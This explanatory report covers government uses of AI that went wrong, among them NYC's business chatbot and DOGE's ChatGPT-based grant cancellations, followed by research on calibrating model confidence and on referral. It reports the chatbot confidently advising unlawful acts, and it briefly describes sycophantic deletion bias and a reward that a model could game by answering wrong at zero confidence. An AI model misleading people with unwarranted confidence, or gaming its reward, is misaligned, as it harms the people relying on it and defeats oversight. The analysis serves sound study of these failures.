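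In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand local rules. It gave wrong answers without expressing any doubt. The Markup, working with local newsrooms, exposed the errors in its March 2024 investigation, *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*.

When asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, New York City's AI chatbot said yes. Quartz got a similar answer when it tried the chatbot, and reported that the state's Department of Labor says employers may not take any part of a tip. Futurism's *Mamdani Is Shutting Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot* quotes the chatbot's reasoning, which correctly described the rules on reporting tips, then concluded that employers could "therefore" keep a portion. A business owner who checked the source would have found a real rule about tips and might not have noticed that it didn't support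 the conclusion.

The chatbot also answered that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. Days after the investigation, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that, in response to new questions from the Associated Press, the chatbot wrongly suggested an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also answered that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, but should assess the damage and inform customers. This advice made the answer look careful, but the chatbot expressed no doubt that serving the cheese was legal.

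Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. THE CITY (2024) reported that he promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". The city strengthened a disclaimer that the answers were not legal advice. A disclaimer may make people more cautious in general, but one that is the same for every answer can't help them tell the good answers from the bad.

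The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that New York City improved some of the chatbot's answers and appeared to restrict the questions it would take. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, Adams's successor, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, almost two years after journalists exposed its errors. Building the chatbot's foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000.

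These reports document what the chatbot answered, but not how many businesses followed its advice. Jevin West of the University of Washington told Offenhartz that people trust government differently, which makes errors more serious when a city promotes such a tool. The disclaimer left business owners to check the law for themselves. Offenhartz also mentions a case in which the company paid for the mistake. A court ordered Air Canada to refund a customer after its chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy.

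New York has since moved to regulate the chatbots that companies use for customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that a rule proposed in October 2026 would require companies to disclose automated systems, let customers talk to a person instead, and keep the systems from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information.

### Grants and contracts sorted by a model

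Public officials have also used models' verdicts to decide which grants to end. In early 2025, two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting body, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. They pasted descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion]?" *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that DOGE adopted the answers wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants.

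ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. Some of these answers may have been right, because the phrase "relate at all" is so broad that a single word in a description could justify a yes. The larger mistake was to treat a yes as a reason to cancel the grant.

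A lawsuit revealed the exchanges, and in May 2026 a federal court ruled the cancellations unconstitutional. The court found that the government had punished disfavoured ideas and had ended grants because they mentioned a particular race or sex. The government argued that ChatGPT had only provided "context". The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were the government's own.

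DOGE also had a model review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans. According to Coglianese, staff asked which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The model flagged some contracts that provided critical safety equipment. Its answers depended partly on what "directly" meant, but it also lacked information it needed, because a contract's wording doesn't show whether a hospital could do the same work with its own staff.

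The employee who wrote the code later admitted that it made mistakes. After leaving the government, he reportedly said he would never recommend that anyone run it and act on its output.

### Models that draft and cut regulations

Some US agencies want to use models to write regulations. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft them with Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, a presenter entered a few keywords and Gemini produced what looked like a formal proposal for a new rule. One employee recalled that the document appeared to lack the actual rule, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

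The presenter estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and expected staff to catch any errors. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a later meeting, "We want good enough," according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. Employees objected that mistakes in transport rules could lead to lawsuits, injuries and deaths. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, but the rule was unpublished, so outsiders could not yet judge the result.

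DOGE proposed a tool called SweetREX for cutting regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the tool would recommend whether to keep, delete or partly delete each rule. The goal was to remove provisions that might go beyond what Congress had legislated, which requires a legal judgment about each one. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision.

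But the instructions made deletion the default. Reviewers had to act only if they disagreed, by recording their objection and reasons, so a hurried reviewer would tend to let wrong deletions through. One of FedScoop's sources also worried that the model would recommend too many deletions because models tend to agree with their users.

The tool's promised time savings were doubtful too. DOGE's presentation estimated that SweetREX would cut the review of more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. Even 36 hours would give one person little more than a second per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the assumptions were "wildly incorrect". It is unclear whether the housing department has changed any rule because of the tool.

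Agencies may also be using AI much less than they plan to. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists 82 uses of AI, but National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) describes adoption as "much more aspirational than real". Many of the uses are routine, such as scheduling and document comparison, and the EPA classifies only one of its deployed uses as high-impact.

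### Why a confident answer does not satisfy a court

A US agency that relies on a model's answer can lose in court even if the answer is right. The Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, including those where the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The agency therefore has to show how it reached its conclusion.

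Coglianese considers the EPA's limit on ozone in outdoor air, which is 70 parts per billion. ChatGPT recommended lowering it to 60 and gave plausible reasons. But Coglianese argues that the new limit would not survive a legal challenge if the head of the EPA cited only that answer. Officials would have to show that they had reviewed the evidence on health and considered the effects of other limits, including the current one, and explain why they chose 60. ChatGPT could produce convincing reasons because people have written so much about ozone, but it had not compared the consequences of the options.

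A more capable system might search the studies, estimate the effects of each limit and draft the whole explanation. That would weaken Coglianese's point that models only produce plausible words, but someone would still have to establish that the analysis was sound. Coglianese accepts that an agency could lawfully rely on an AI tool, even for important decisions, if it had validated the tool and remained responsible for the result.

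A tool is easiest to validate when it does one narrow task many times. An agency that wants a model to check whether permit applications include every required document could run it on 1,000 old applications and compare its errors with those of experienced staff. Coglianese argues that if the tool were shown to be better than people, deliberately refusing to use it would itself almost certainly be arbitrary.

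There is no such record for the ozone limit, because the EPA sets essentially one national standard per pollutant. Part of the problem may still be testable. For example, the results of earlier changes could be used to check a model's forecasts of how many hospital visits a lower limit would prevent. How much cost those prevented visits would justify is a policy judgment that no such test can settle.

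*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) proposes that agencies should not use a model's output if checking it takes as much work as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can readily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but checking a claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision would mean redoing the research.

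The essay also suggests asking a model the same question several times, since disagreement among its answers can reveal uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct, because answers can be repeatable but less accurate, as some were in Costello and colleagues' test.

Leaving the final decision to a person is not enough if that person approves the model's output without evaluating it. The housing department's proposed process kept a human in charge, and DARPA's planned tool for screening proposals does too, but so did the review of humanities grants. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* therefore recommends that agencies generate no more text than their staff have time to evaluate.

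Ascher describes the ruling on those grants as resting on free speech and equal protection, not on the quality of the agency's reasoning, so it does not settle how courts will treat AI-drafted regulations. Former federal officials still see a risk that courts will overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

### Error rates and unreported answers

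These cases don't show how often the systems were wrong. A chatbot that answers 100,000 questions with 99% accuracy still gives 1,000 wrong answers, enough for many news stories, and a chatbot with 60% accuracy could produce the same stories. Journalists also choose questions likely to expose problems, and they rarely report on business owners who got correct advice on a permit.

New York officials, by contrast, had an incentive to emphasise the chatbot's successes. A city spokesperson told Quartz that it had given "thousands of people" timely, accurate answers. Even if that was true, we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many people got wrong answers. Different news organisations quickly found serious mistakes, which suggests that errors were not rare on the subjects they chose but is weak evidence about other subjects.

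Public cases also overrepresent mistaken approvals, because mistaken rejections are harder to discover. If a chatbot approves an unlawful act, a journalist can compare its answer with the law, or a worker may complain. A business that is wrongly told a lawful act is forbidden may drop the idea and never learn of the mistake. Similarly, an inventor who builds a machine that a model wrongly called feasible will find out that it doesn't work, but one who abandons a workable design because a model called it impossible probably won't discover the error.

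The cases can't measure calibration either, because the published answers contain no probabilities and are not a random sample.

A city could estimate its chatbot's error rate by having lawyers grade the answers to a random sample of questions from the chatbot's logs. If 20 of 200 answers were wrong, the error rate would probably be between 7% and 15%. To test calibration as well, the city would have to record the chatbot's confidence in each answer before the lawyers graded it.

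## Experiments that try to improve the judgments

Researchers have tried to improve language models' judgments by giving the models more evidence, correcting the confidence they state, rewarding calibrated confidence during training, and passing doubtful cases to another judge.

### More evidence about a claim

Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026), in *Experiments or Outcomes?*, tested whether giving models more information improves their feasibility judgments, using claims from *Matter-of-Fact*. A language model read each claim's source paper and listed up to ten experiments and up to five outcomes. Five models then judged whether the claim was feasible, given the claim alone or the claim with the experiments, the outcomes, or both. When the models received lists, they saw either the full lists or a random half.

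One claim is that adding a little germanium to the superconductor LaRu₃Si₂ raises the temperature below which it superconducts from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. According to the list of experiments, the researchers made samples with different amounts of germanium and measured their resistance, magnetism and heat capacity. The list of outcomes shows that the temperature did not rise, which is enough to reject the claim.

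The table shows accuracy on *Matter-of-Fact*, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Claim alone | Half the experiments | All experiments | Half the outcomes | All outcomes | Half of both | All of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 67% | 66% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 61% | 64% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 69% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
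| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 67% | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 68% | 66% | 66% | 66% |

Experiment descriptions made four of the five models less accurate. With half the descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67% to 48%, about as good as a coin toss, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok fell by 8 to 11 points. GPT-5.1 hardly changed.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that outcomes are more reliable than experiment descriptions and tend to improve accuracy. The table supports the first conclusion much better than the second. Giving models all the outcomes changed accuracy by −2 to +4 points, but results typically varied by 3 or 4 points between runs. GPT-5.1 scored 68% without outcomes and 66% with all of them. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the labels perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, fell in all five models,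 by 0.02 to 0.09. The coefficient also depends on how readily a model accepts claims, so these small falls don't show that outcomes made the judgments worse, but they aren't evidence of a benefit.

An accuracy of 66% is surprisingly low, because the outcomes came from the same papers as the answers. When Jansen and colleagues gave o4-mini the whole source paper, it reached 96%. The five models' accuracies also differed by 8 points on the claims alone, but by no more than 2 points once the models had all the outcomes. Both results would make sense if the outcome summaries often left out a detail that the claim depends on, such as an exact temperature. Mohammadi and colleagues checked a sample of the summaries by hand but give no overall error rate. Four of the five examples they publish passed completely.

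They explain the harm from partial evidence as anchoring: a model commits to a verdict based on the fragment it has instead of becoming less certain. They also suggest that models treat an experiment on the same topic as support for a claim without checking whether it tests that claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a similar finding from question answering, where large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the supplied text was insufficient.

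A simpler explanation is that experiment descriptions made models more likely to answer "feasible". Mohammadi and colleagues also tested the models on REASONS, a set of statements supported by published papers, so the right answer is always "feasible". Giving GPT-4o half the experiment descriptions raised its accuracy there from 79% to 99%, and the other four models improved by 1 to 13 points. On *Matter-of-Fact*, GPT-4o's scores with half the descriptions are what one would expect if it had judged more than 90% of the claims feasible.

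The experiment can't separate anchoring from a general shift towards "feasible". The published prompt told models to base their verdict on the supplied evidence and to choose a label even when the evidence was insufficient. Models could express doubt only in their explanations, and gave no probabilities that might have shown a drop in confidence.

The company's proposal also describes experiments that have no results yet. More detail about the planned tests might make a model more likely to approve the additive without giving it any better reason to.

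### Combining separate scores

Another approach is to have a model judge each piece of evidence separately, as FARSCAPE does, and then combine the results. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested this on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In half of them, the court had found that a state violated the European Convention. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case and estimated the chance of a violation. They also scored every paragraph, and software used Bayes' rule and related methods to combine those scores.

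Combining the scores more than doubled expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.158 to 0.457 for Opus and from 0.205 to 0.463 for GPT-5.5. It did not improve discrimination. Opus had an AUROC of 0.83 when it judged whole cases directly and 0.82 with the combined scores, while GPT-5.5 had 0.85 and 0.78.

In one case that shows the problem, a man had a child with a married woman, and the national courts rejected his paternity claim as too late without considering the child's interests. Opus gave the case a 70% chance of a violation and scored its nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97. Combining the nine scores with Bayes' rule gave a 12% chance, but the court found a violation.

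The software had started from the 89.8% violation rate in the training cases, which is odds of about 8.8 to 1, and updated it with

combined odds = 8.8 × (odds from paragraph 1 / 8.8) × (odds from paragraph 2 / 8.8) × …

A score of 0.70 from Opus indicates a likely violation, but the formula divided its odds of 2.3 to 1 by 8.8 and counted the paragraph as evidence against one. A simple average of the nine scores gives 0.79. Across all 200 cases, averaging kept ECE at 0.160 for Opus and lowered it to 0.125 for GPT-5.5. Combining separate scores therefore requires knowing what starting point the model used for them.

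### Correcting stated confidence

If a model is consistently overconfident, its user can adjust the numbers afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, works on the log-odds of the stated confidence c:

log-odds = ln(c / (1 − c))

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back into a probability. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. With T = 2, the log-odds become 1.10, which is odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. With the same T, 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.10 becomes 0.25, and 0.50 doesn't change.

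Lowering the model's 90% judgments to 75% is right if those judgments prove true 75% of the time. The correction can change a decision when the company needs more than a 75% chance of success to go ahead. For example, if a failure costs the company four times what a success earns, it breaks even at an 80% chance of success, so it would go ahead at 90% but not at 75%.

Temperature scaling can't make the model better at telling good plans from bad ones, because it keeps the plans in the same order and so leaves AUROC unchanged. When it lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.75, a threshold of 0.75 selects the same plans that a threshold of 0.90 selected before. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves this for every strictly increasing correction. The verdicts don't change either. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*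 (2026), temperature scaling improved the calibration of a Gemma model on yes-or-no questions about causes, but every wrong answer remained wrong.

A single temperature also can't move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, no temperature will make it calibrated. Shen tested eleven small open models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so no temperature could bring its ECE below 0.276, and the best result was 0.283. Platt scaling, which Sarkar used on the financial promotions, adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them, and it lowered the model's ECE to 0.060.

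A correction can lower calibration error without helping a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling cut the ECE of Gemma 3 1B on the science questions from 0.687 to 0.030, but the model's AUROC was 0.516, barely above chance. Its corrected confidence was therefore close to 25.5%, its overall accuracy, on nearly every question, whether the answer was right or wrong.

These corrections must be fitted on cases that have known answers and resemble the new cases. Shen used 200 labelled questions for each task. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, so a stated 0.90 would become 0.91 on the science questions and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Platt scaling cut a small Llama model's ECE on factual questions from 0.568 to 0.008. However, it fitted the correction on half of a dataset and tested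 it on the other half, so the test cases closely resembled those used for fitting.

The company would need past proposals for similar additives, along with the model's confidence before each trial and the trial's result. Akasukpe and colleagues calibrated three models against one another instead of against known answers, which made Claude's calibration worse.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

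Developers can also change the training itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to give an answer and a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward simplifies to

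p² − (q − p)²

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.27 for stating 90%. If the reward consisted only of the squared-error penalty, a model could get a perfect calibration score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from what remained. They tested the model on similar questions and on six sets unlike the training data, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

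| | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, similar questions | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, similar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, unfamiliar questions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, unfamiliar questions | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

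On unfamiliar questions, the new reward more than halved the calibration error left by ordinary training, but the remaining average gap of 21 points is large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks is often high, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern. With the new reward, ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 after ordinary training.

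The calibration reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) much more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

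This training requires answers that software can check. Untried syntheses have no known results, and a new law has too few court rulings to train on, so a developer would have to train on other questions and hope that the calibration carries over. The unfamiliar questions in this experiment all had known answers, so they don't show how well the calibration would carry over to plans that nobody has tried.

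In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that calibration training did little to separate a model's confidence in right answers from its confidence in wrong ones. They compared questions that models trained in three different ways all answered correctly with questions they all answered incorrectly. The model trained with the calibration reward averaged 0.45 confidence in its right answers and 0.39 in its wrong ones.

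Luo and colleagues therefore based the reward on the order of the confidence ratings. Their method ranks a batch of answers by confidence and gives each a weight that rises with its rank. In a batch of three, the weights from least to most confident would be 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The method adds the weights of right answers to the reward and subtracts those of wrong ones, so confident mistakes reduce it the most. The resulting model's average confidence was 0.89 on right answers and 0.52 on wrong ones. It sorted right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained with the calibration reward, but its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.24 against 0.05 on questions like those in training.

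They also tested the models on unfamiliar medical exam questions, aiming for 75% accuracy on the answers each model kept rather than handed off to someone else. The models got 57% to 59% right if they answered everything. The calibration-trained model kept 1.4% of the questions and got 72.2% of those right (13 of 18). The ranking-trained model kept 3.0% and got 78.9% right (30 of 38). With so few questions, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

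### Referral to an expert

In referral, the model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. This can reduce mistakes without making the model more accurate. Saka tested referral on the human-rights cases. In the table, the accuracy on kept cases is 100% minus the error rate on those cases, which is the share of all cases that the system kept and got wrong divided by the share it kept.

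| System | Cases kept | Accuracy on kept cases | Share of errors referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 51% | 86% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with combined scores | 22% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 59% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 with combined scores | 22% | 80% | 87% |

Saka argues that combining the paragraph scores makes referral safer because it sends more of the errors to a person. But the combined system also referred 78% of all cases, and referring 78% at random would have caught about 78% of the errors. Opus alone referred 49% of cases and caught 69% of its errors, which is a much larger improvement over random choice than the combined system's. It was also more accurate on the cases it did not refer.

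In another test, on 1,000 cases, Saka tuned the thresholds to make at least 95% of the kept decisions correct. The system kept 14% of the cases and got 96.8% of those right. An untuned version kept 29% and got 85.9% of those right. A program that counted words scored the paragraphs in this test, instead of a language model.

The Court had found a violation in 89.8% of these 1,000 cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have got 89.8% right without referring any to a lawyer. The untuned system was less accurate than that on the cases it kept. The tuned system gained 7 points by referring 86% of the cases. It also missed its accuracy target for cases without a violation in 46% of the random splits of the data that Saka tried. Saka works for a legal AI company and recommends this kind of system, but reports these limits.

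Referring a model's least confident verdicts to experts doesn't make the remaining verdicts more reliable if the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Suppose a model judges 80 of 100 proposals correctly, and a company keeps the 30 most confident verdicts and sends the rest to experts. About 24 of the 30 will be right, which is still 80%, even though the company has paid for 70 expert reviews.

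Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 test items and asked whether they wanted to keep or withdraw each answer, and whether they would bet on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, since it was right on 94.3% of the answers it kept and 94.4% of those it withdrew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, with accuracy rising from 92.7% on all items to 98.7% on the 30% it was most confident about.

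DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. It was right on 25.3% of the answers it kept and 98.6% of those it withdrew. A referral system that relied on its choices would have sent mostly correct answers to an expert and acted on mostly wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.031, so reversing its ratings would have given an almost perfect 0.969. Such a strong reversal may mean that the model misunderstood the question about keeping answers rather than misjudged its own work. The company could discover either problem by testing the system on past cases. The cases would need to be of the same type as those the system will handle, because even Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.965 on one type of task and 0.485 on another.

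Well-calibrated confidence scores can still be a poor basis for referral. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared ways of scoring confidence in a small model's answers, about 81% of which were right. The model's own stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07. But it took only eight different values across more than 10,000 answers, and it was hardly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A threshold of 0.5 let through nearly all the answers, including most of the wrong ones.

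A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had a worse ECE, 0.22, but was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the same threshold, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers. Nearly all of these questions asked the model to find an answer in a supplied passage. On 164 questions without a passage, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.62, so it might not help much with judging an untried plan.

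Model judges can make confident mistakes when the evidence is mixed. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a panel of model judges that wrongly took a side in 28 cases, with an average confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts. A confidence threshold high enough to remove most of the mistakes would also remove many of the correct verdicts.

The person or system that receives the difficult cases matters too. If the model keeps a share k of the cases, is right on a share a of those, and the second judge is right on a share e of the rest, then

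overall accuracy = k · a + (1 − k) · e

Referral raises overall accuracy only if the second judge does better on the referred cases than the model would have done. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that referral lowered accuracy on biomedical questions. A small specialised model was 94.1% accurate alone, but accuracy fell to 92.9% when its least confident 10% of answers went to a larger general model, so the larger model did more than 10 points worse on those questions. Human specialists may also be least reliable on the cases that a model finds hardest, and a company can only find out by checking their verdicts against outcomes.

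Showing that a referral system is safe takes many cases. Shen used 200 labelled questions per task and required 95% statistical confidence that the error rate on kept answers was below a set limit. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and task passed with a limit of 20%, and none passed with a limit of 10%. One of the three was Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, which kept 44% of the questions and got 14% of those wrong, compared with 21.5% wrong across all the questions.

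To have the same statistical confidence that at most 5% of kept verdicts were wrong, the battery company would need at least 59 kept verdicts, all of them correct. A system that kept its verdicts on 14% of proposals would have to judge about 420 past proposals with known outcomes to produce that many.
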